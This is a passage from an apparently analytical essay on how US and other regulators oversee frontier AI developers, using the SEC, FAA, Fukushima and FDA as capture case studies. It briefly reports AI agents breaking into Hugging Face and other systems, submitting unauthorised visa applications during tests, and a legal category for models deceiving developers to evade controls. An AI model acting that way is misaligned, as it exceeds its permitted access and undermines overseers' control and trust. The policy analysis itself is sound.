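Real companies have other reasons to obey. Managers may care about safety, and an investigation can frighten investors. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. A small fine may therefore have some effect if it comes with an embarrassing public finding, but a company that expects to make billions from an early release may accept the embarrassment.

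Fines cannot deter adequately when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets can save $300 million by leaving out a safeguard, and this creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion. Even if punishment is certain after a disaster, its expected loss is at most $100 million, however large the fine, so it can expect to gain at least $200 million by taking the risk.

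Enforcement after the fact works best for harms that money can repair. A court can order refunds for customers whom a chatbot company overcharged, but it cannot reverse an epidemic that an AI model helped somebody start. Legislatures can reduce this problem by outlawing dangerous conduct even when it has not yet hurt anyone, as they do with drunk driving. The enforcer then needs more expertise, because it has to notice the conduct without a disaster to draw attention to it.

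### How the SEC missed Madoff

A severe penalty is of little use if the enforcer cannot recognise the crime. Bernard Madoff was sentenced to 150 years in prison for running a Ponzi scheme, but the SEC did not catch him. He confessed in December 2008, more than 16 years after the agency received the first serious complaint about him.

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated the failure, and his office searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints. One was sent in three versions between 2000 and 2005, the last of which listed about 30 warning signs and was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". In another, a hedge fund manager pointed out that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's returns.

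The SEC could examine Madoff's firm, request records from other institutions and take testimony under oath. It conducted two investigations and three examinations, but never confirmed with an independent third party that his trades had taken place. It had several chances:

- **1992:** Staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, a central record-keeper for securities, but got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
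- **2004–05, first examination:** Staff drafted a request to a brokers' association for trading data and never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review.
- **2004–05, second examination:** A financial institution that Madoff claimed to use replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. The official who received the reply did not follow it up, and the examiners testified that they never saw it.
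- **2006:** Madoff testified that he cleared trades through the Depository Trust Company and provided his account number. He later said he had thought it was "game over" and was "astonished" that the SEC did not check, according to Insurance Journal (2009).

Kotz blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and a narrow focus. In the 2004 and 2005 examinations, staff mostly looked for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), although the complaints questioned whether Madoff was trading at all. They caught him in contradictions but accepted implausible explanations. Two offices were conducting almost identical examinations without knowing it until Madoff told one about the other.

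There is little evidence that this was capture. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no financial or other improper connection that had influenced the staff's work, and concluded that a former SEC official's romance with Madoff's niece had not influenced it either. Examiners may have deferred to Madoff because he was a former chairman of Nasdaq, which would fit Kwak's theory of cultural capture, but inexperience explains their behaviour at least as well. Kotz's outside consultants considered third-party verification the most critical step in investigating a suspected Ponzi scheme, although hindsight makes any missed clue look obvious.

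AI investigators could make the same mistake by relying on a developer's own logs. The cloud company that rents computers to the developer has separate records, as does the owner of any website an AI agent has entered. An investigator should request these records directly from the companies and owners who hold them, but she first has to know that the records exist and what they would show.

### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

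The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, one day after technology leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of about 50 pages each. The agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not announced legal action against either company (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

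The FTC's authority covers business practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers. This authority is easier to apply to a false claim about privacy than to an AI agent that breaks into another company. The simplest case to bring over AI safety would be against a developer that advertised secure testing and did not provide it. A developer that promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, so such enforcement can give companies a reason to say less about safety.

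The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as apparently more interested in American industry leadership than in regulation. One person should not be responsible for both promoting an industry and investigating it. Political control can also make enforcement too harsh on a company the government dislikes, which can distort safety enforcement as badly as capture does. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The FTC said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but it gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is treating the companies equally.

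The investigation will also test the agency's expertise. In September Ferguson said that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own, but OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". To settle this disagreement, the FTC needs people who can interpret the logs. METR has done that work, but Infobae reports that the FTC is also investigating METR, so the agency can hardly use METR as a neutral adviser.

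### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have written laws specifically for frontier developers, so their attorneys general do not have to rely only on older consumer law. Under *California SB 53* (2025), reports of serious incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

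| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
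| Expected cost to the invented developer (20% chance of getting caught) | $200,000 | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| Who seeks the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Both laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, so the laws cover some dangers that arise before release. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer violates its own framework, even if nobody was harmed. But each developer writes its own framework, and vague commitments are hard to violate. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model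 releases*). The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI's commitment was specific.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind involves a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count only under the fourth, and OpenAI would first judge whether it did.

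Whistleblowers can make up for some missing reports. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Engineers who don't work on safety risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

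SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. New York's office will be able to write rules and require additional reports, so it could become more like an expert agency. Each developer will have to pay a share of the office's costs. This is safer than letting developers choose and pay their own examiner, because they can't switch to another one after a bad report.

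IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that an earlier version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 90% cut clearly favours developers, but that alone does not prove capture. The original penalties would also have been weak, since the hypothetical developer's expected penalty would have been only $2 million for a first violation and $6 million for a later one.

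Ramzanali and Lenhart object that state and federal measures like these depend on a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, which the United States lacks. One advantage of the current arrangement is that several enforcers can act independently. If the FTC drops its investigation, California can continue its lawsuit. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. Congress could remove much of this protection by overriding state AI laws, so a company that wanted weaker enforcement might do better to lobby Congress than to fight each state in court.

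### Investigating accidents without punishing anyone

A company facing a penalty has good reason to say as little as possible. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, avoids part of this problem because it cannot fine anyone or change a safety rule. It can demand evidence, and it publishes an accident's probable cause, along with recommendations that regulators and companies may reject. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use the underlying facts.

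An engineer has less to lose by admitting a mistake to an investigator who cannot punish her employer. The investigator can also examine causes that involved no breach of the law, such as a confusing cockpit display or an AI test environment that everyone believed was isolated. An enforcer might stop once it could prove a breach. Because the NTSB does not regulate airlines, it can criticise the agency that does, whereas a regulator investigating an accident might have to admit that its own approval was wrong.

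Companies can ignore advice from an accident investigator such as the NTSB, which cannot compensate victims or deter a company that profits from taking risks. Another body therefore has to enforce the law, but an OpenAI engineer who expected California Attorney General Rob Bonta to sue might stay silent even with the accident investigator. Separating investigation from enforcement would work better if the law protected what employees told the investigator and let the attorney general collect the same facts independently. Some prosecutions would become harder, but the industry would learn more about preventing accidents.

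The NTSB is also exposed to industry influence. It lets airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff to its investigations because they know the aircraft best. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, but the companies can still influence how investigators interpret the evidence. An AI accident board would probably depend on developers even more, since few independent specialists can analyse the behaviour of frontier models.

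From 2027, California's emergency office must publish annual reports on AI incidents. The reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so other developers may learn how often incidents happen but are unlikely to learn how to prevent them. An accident board could publish a detailed account of what caused each incident, leaving out anything an attacker could copy.

A police-style body would also need evidence. Airliners carry flight recorders because the law requires them. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, but it has no similar requirement for their AI agents' logs.

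## Security agencies as AI regulators

A security agency can examine a model before it harms anyone, and it has information about foreign hackers that no attorney general has. In 2026 the United States moved substantially towards this form of oversight, although Congress passed no law establishing it.

### What a security agency brings

The obvious American candidate is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. Its staff have security clearances, so they can compare a model's abilities with attacks that foreign governments have tried. They can also test it against systems that private evaluators are not allowed to access. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told the Senate Banking Committee that, according to the agency's head, Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours.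 Francis Fukuyama, who quotes Warner in Persuasion, notes that experts later added caveats. Even so, an outside evaluator such as METR could not have run that test.

The NSA also has buildings and networks designed to keep out foreign spies. A CFR essay co-written by the NSA's former chief AI officer points out that brokerage examiners have never produced a finding that was itself a national-security asset, but AI examiners soon will. If they work entirely apart from the intelligence agencies, the United States might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

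National-security powers can also be used quickly. A civilian agency usually has to propose a rule, invite comments and defend the result in court, but the Commerce Department needed only a private letter to restrict two Anthropic models in June. Although Commerce is not an intelligence agency, its export-control office acts on national-security grounds and did not have to explain the decision publicly.

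However, this expertise is narrow. Professional hackers can judge a model's hacking skills, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether it deceives its developer or harms a vulnerable teenager. CFR doubts that the public would trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

### A review from access to order

The executive order of 2 June 2026, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the bones of a voluntary review. A developer with a new model that can write cyberattacks would go through roughly these steps:

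1. The developer asks whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of hacking ability and after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director.
2. If it is covered, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with its first outside partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the company.
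3. Cleared staff test the model. They might set it loose on a copy of a military network, or check whether it finds flaws that foreign hackers are already exploiting.
4. The staff write a classified finding. The government can share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so an engineer without a clearance might learn that the model failed but not which attack it completed.
5. Officials ask the developer to add safeguards, delay the release or begin with trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

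The order gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and it expressly authorises no licensing or preclearance requirement. An official who wants to force a delay needs authority from another law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who thought the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" by leaving the framework voluntary.

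The review has other gaps. A model is "covered" only for its hacking ability, so one that could help a bioterrorist but not a hacker would not qualify. Like any pre-release check, the review would also miss an accident during internal testing. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether two companies with similar models received similar treatment.

### The months before the order

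In the year's first clash, which was over a contract, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. Fukuyama explains that this meant the Pentagon and its contractors could not use the company's models without risking legal liability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls the move retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and spying on Americans. EFF is not neutral, since it filed a brief opposing the sanctions, but a court did issue a preliminary injunction blocking them while the case continues. EFF estimates that the sanctions would otherwise have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

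In April Anthropic announced Mythos and gave it to only a handful of organisations, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The White House then began considering reviewing models before release. One option was to put the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge of the reviews, according to a New York Times report cited in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

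President Trump was due to sign a federal AI review order on 21 May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony. He said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A source quoted by Lawfare said the president "just hates regulation". Chen's *Trump Pulled the Federal AI Review Order at the Last Minute* summarises press reports that the president had taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. If these second-hand reports are right, they would be good evidence that two heads of AI companies had access to the president just before he withdrew the order. They would be weaker evidence of capture, because a president who dislikes regulation may not have needed persuading.

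### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The June order was a slimmed-down version of the one Trump had dropped. On 5 June he also signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to speed up that use and deepen partnerships with AI companies.

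A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a licence. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company of a new restriction. Commerce had previously sent such letters to Nvidia about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Under "deemed export" rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the restriction also covered some of Anthropic's employees.

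The company had no reliable way to check every user's citizenship overnight, so it switched off both models for everybody. They stayed off for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction in another letter on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

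The episode did not help the credibility of voluntary review. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview before the release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that agencies still had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework when Commerce acted. McGuire says the administration was not enforcing the AI model export controls it had inherited from President Biden. It therefore applied a special rule to one company while ignoring the general one. The administration may have had a good secret reason for this, but outsiders could not know.

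### The pressure on OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a secondary source, writes that the request came with a personal warning call from Lutnick. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

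Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook found that OpenAI had also made significant changes to the model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The companies have an interest in thinking so, but outsiders can't judge whether they are right because the government has not published its evidence.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now "voluntary" in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but its description seems fair. A company can refuse a request in theory, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. In September it went further, reportedly asking that new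 models be kept from the UK AI Security Institute.

### The civilian testers beside the NSA

The United States already had a civilian office for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. Hatheway reports that CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The last three signed theirs in May, a day after news broke that the White House was considering its own reviews.

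The June order does not mention CAISI. It directs officials to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, and lets the NSA decide which models to cover. Industry sources told the New York Times that CAISI had been "sidelined".

Hatheway accepts that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but does not consider them independent, since the office depends on companies' consent and describes itself as their "primary point of contact" in government. Giving the NSA more authority reduces that dependence but also makes the work less visible to the public. A sensible division would have CAISI run every test that doesn't require secrets and publish the results, while the NSA handles the rest. CAISI could then hire the many good AI researchers who are foreign or unwilling to go through a security clearance.

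### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of the AI industry's super PAC.

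The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Adopting its charter gave it 120 days to report, so its report is due on 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report will cover risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. The charter also asks whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Michael is building a reporting system in the meantime. The president's science advisers, led by Sacks, are preparing a separate study of the risks.

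The group coordinates departments and makes recommendations, so any binding order has to come from a department with legal authority. Still, its early work included a good deal of telling companies what to do. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Clayton's account of ordering the company to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. This was much faster than a lawsuit, but it worked because Anthropic complied, either willingly or because it thought refusing would be unwise.

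US administration officials met on 3 December with the six companies that signed September's White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, besides hiring auditors this month, the companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then, though the accord remains voluntary.

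### The argument over presidential control

The administration argues that cooperation gets powerful technology into the right hands quickly without what the June order calls "overly burdensome regulation". Clayton wants a conversation candid enough to keep the government informed at each step without holding developers back. The strongest argument for this approach is that the danger arose before any law addressed it. If the NSA's head believed that a model could break into secret systems within hours, it would have been irresponsible to wait for Congress. The Center for American Progress concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Fukuyama adds that technological change would soon make detailed statutory rules obsolete, so somebody needs discretion.

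The critics come from across the political spectrum and mostly object to how the president has used his power. The day after the June directive, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody had expected it and that such opacity conflicts with the rule of law. In July the Cato Institute (2026) called for any restriction to come with published reasons and a chance to appeal, under a system established by Congress. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it.

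Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, predict that companies will hold back new models if they can't tell what might trigger a ban. Rasser would add milder remedies, since officials currently choose between private pressure and an emergency shutdown. Even the companies seem to want rules, as The Next Web (2026) reports that executives regard the improvised approach as more damaging than anything Biden proposed.

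The critics have the stronger argument, because the government can keep a test secret without keeping the whole procedure secret. It could publish the kinds of danger it tests for, the deadline for a decision and the remedies it may impose, while keeping the test questions classified. A judge could hear appeals in closed session. These changes would slow the NSA very little, and developers would at least know what they had to pass.

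### What secrecy does to the risk of capture

Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing evidence that might reveal a regulator's favour to a company. In the earlier invented example, a second monitor with a 90% chance of finding a failed test cut the reward needed for an honest report from $20 million to $2 million. If classifying the test lowers that chance to 10%, the reward needed rises to $18 million.

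Security agencies have some defences against capture. They check their employees' finances, restrict access to files and answer to inspectors general and congressional committees that can read classified material. These measures are probably good at catching bribery, but less suited to catching a lenient judgement that everyone involved shares and no outsider can challenge. At the December meeting, for example, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography pose no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be right, but some of the companies offering this reassurance had made such discoveries themselves, and an independent cryptographer would want to see the evidence.

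### The state as a customer

A security agency that reviews AI models also works for a government that wants to use them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum highlights agreements the Pentagon made in May with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so an NSA tester who finds a serious flaw in one of those systems is giving bad news to her own department, which may have come to rely on the product. This makes the finding awkward to report even if the developer has offered her nothing.

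Officials' moves into industry jobs are another channel of influence, and the best data on them come from the defence industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2008 that 52 contractors had employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 of them could have been working on contracts connected with their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had personally overseen. In 2021 the GAO reported that 14 large contractors had employed 1,718 such officials in 2019.

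The two totals show that officials commonly move from the Pentagon to its suppliers. They do not show whether the practice grew, because they cover different numbers of companies. They also do not show that any official did a contractor a favour, and the evidence on SEC lawyers is a warning against assuming it. AI companies are now suppliers too, and an official with a security clearance who understands their models would be an attractive recruit. The other 413 cases are harder to prevent with a rule than the rare nine, because an official can be useful to a contractor simply by knowing whom to call.

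### Serving the government of the day

So far, the American record looks more like a government controlling an industry than an industry controlling its regulator. Anthropic lost a Pentagon customer, faced sanctions that a court blocked, and then had to switch off two products. Security officials may have had sound reasons for the last step. But because the same administration had already tried to punish the company in a separate dispute, every later action against it looks suspicious.

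The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical cases of how a secret system could favour friends. Officials might give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and deny it to the other party's. They might also delay one company's release while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The second case would come closest to capture if the competitor had asked for the delay, but either would serve the public badly.

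Investigations could come under the same control. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. If asked, prosecutors should notify the task force when they want to open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Coordination can stop two offices from unknowingly investigating the same company, as two did with Madoff. It also gives a president who wants to protect or punish a developer one place to apply pressure.

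### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once gave one secretive body the job of both promoting a dangerous technology and making it safe. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the nuclear programme, including weapons. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the commission to both encourage and regulate the new industry.

The two jobs soon conflicted. WASH-740, a 1957 study for the commission, estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress passed a law that year capping liability for an accident at $560 million, 8% of that damage. A mid-1960s update for larger reactors raised the worst case to as many as 45,000 deaths, but the commission did not publish it until 1973. These were extreme scenarios that assumed safety systems would fail, and the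 commission had some reason to fear that people would misread them. But an agency responsible only for safety would have had much less reason to withhold them.

Congress split the commission with a 1974 law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research, development and weapons. Congress itself had given the old commission conflicting duties by law, so calling it captured would be too simple. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar problem, and Ferguson's two jobs are only part of it. The force is supposed to keep America ahead in AI and also recommend how to control the risks, and its members include an official of a department that buys from AI companies. A new safety regulator should have no duty to help the industry stay ahead.

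### China's regulator

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also its main internet censor and is closely tied to the Communist Party. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment, and require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for developers to check, and the first eight are categorised as violations of those values. Some of the eight, such as promoting terrorism, would worry any government, but they also include threats to the socialist system. China's example shows that the country is willing and able to regulate its AI companies, contrary to a belief that is common in Washington, according to Lawfare. It is also a reason to define a security agency's remit narrowly, because an official who can delay a model that helps hackers can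 also demand that it stop criticising the government. If the demand is secret, users will not know why the model avoids the topic.

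## Expert agencies that approve models before release

### From application to decision

Like a security agency, an expert agency can examine a model before its release, but it is a civilian body that works under a published law and normally has to give reasons for its decisions. Suppose a developer needs the agency's approval before it can release a model that can write cyberattacks. The developer submits its test results, including those with the safeguards off, and a plan for who will get access. The agency's engineers look for gaps, question the developer's staff and repeat the most important tests themselves. The agency can then approve the model, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as limiting access to vetted security firms.

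Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. An investigator who suspects that a company is hiding a test result has to find it, while an approval agency can delay its decision until the company provides the result. If the developer never ran the test, the agency can require it to do so, even if the developer truthfully says it found nothing.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 why staying silent then stops being an advantage. Suppose ten developers have models with danger scores from 1 to 10, and the agency assumes that any developer who hides its score has the average score of those who stay silent. If nobody reveals a score, the agency assumes 5.5, so the developers with scores from 1 to 5 reveal theirs. The remaining scores average 8, so the developers with 6 and 7 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the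 developer of the most dangerous model is silent, and the agency can infer that its score is 10. The argument relies on developers being unable to fake scores and on the agency having the expertise to know which scores to ask for.

An agency that controls market entry is also more valuable to capture. If a model would earn $10 million a day, getting approval 90 days sooner is worth $900 million to its developer. If favours cost the developer $5 for every $1 of benefit to officials, as in the earlier example, it could offer them benefits worth up to $180 million. It might spend as much to get the agency to delay a competitor's model, which a police-style body can rarely do.

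### Boeing's employees at the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, but manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking for it. Boeing selects and pays the employees who represent the FAA inside the company. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

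Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both had a new program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. In each crash, the sensor gave false readings and the pilots could not regain control.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The certification work assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees representing the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists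 at Boeing's urging, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system, so FAA engineers had not given it special attention.

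Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion.

A company can deceive a regulator without capturing it. The evidence of capture is stronger where FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts, though the managers may have found Boeing's engineering argument convincing. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the government should improve the delegation system rather than replace it. Congress took roughly that course in December 2020, when it gave the FAA the power to approve the people Boeing selects for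 delegated work and made it illegal for the company to interfere with that work.

An AI agency could end up in the FAA's position. If it had too few engineers to run its own tests, it would be tempted to let developers' staff run them and to check only the paperwork. It would also need to know about every significant change made after its first review. The version of MCAS on the planes that crashed was different from the one the FAA had first examined.

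### Japan's nuclear regulator

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the Tokyo Electric Power Company, the plant's operator.

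The commission gave several reasons for considering the regulator captured:

- **Known danger:** By 2006 both TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency did not make the company protect the plant.
- **Conflicting duties:** The agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission had combined the same two jobs.
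- **Weaker expertise:** Officials knew less than the companies and relied on them for technical judgements.
- **Industry pressure:** TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its reactors' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. It lobbied through the power companies' federation to delay or soften them.
- **Borrowed arguments:** In the early 1990s a second safety body asked the power companies to explain in writing why they did not need to prepare for a long blackout.

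TEPCO also controlled what the regulator knew. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the ground around the reactors that were later damaged was about 10 metres above sea level. The company gave the regulator this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

This case comes closer than most to passing Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, because the commission documented the company's motive and efforts as well as the lenient outcome. An understaffed regulator inside a ministry that promotes the industry would be at risk of capture in any country, so Kurokawa is less convincing when he blames Japanese habits, such as reluctance to question authority, in his foreword to the English edition.

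Approval before operation did not prevent the accident, because the plant had been running since 1971 and the most important evidence emerged decades later. By then, acting on it would have meant expensive building work or closing reactors that customers relied on. An AI agency could face the same pressure within months if thousands of businesses had built products on a model the agency later judged dangerous. The law should therefore specify in advance what new evidence reopens an approval.

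Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the economy ministry. The law that created the authority also restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, which gave staff one less reason to please those ministries.

### Drug fees and deadlines

In the 1980s patients and drug companies complained that the FDA took too long to approve medicines. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. It now usually aims to finish a review in ten months, or six for a drug that could be a major improvement. A drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses a deadline, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal.

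The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work in 2022. That figure fits the drug programme better than the whole agency, which also regulates food and gets about half its money from taxpayers. The institute criticises the FDA for reporting to companies on how it spent their fees and whether it met its deadlines, and for meeting with companies much more often than with the public.

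Deadlines may make reviewers less careful. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, co-author of the three-part test, and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to later need a severe safety warning or be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that the links were not statistically significant after correction. Carpenter's team maintained that the pattern remained after the corrections. In a fuller 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems.

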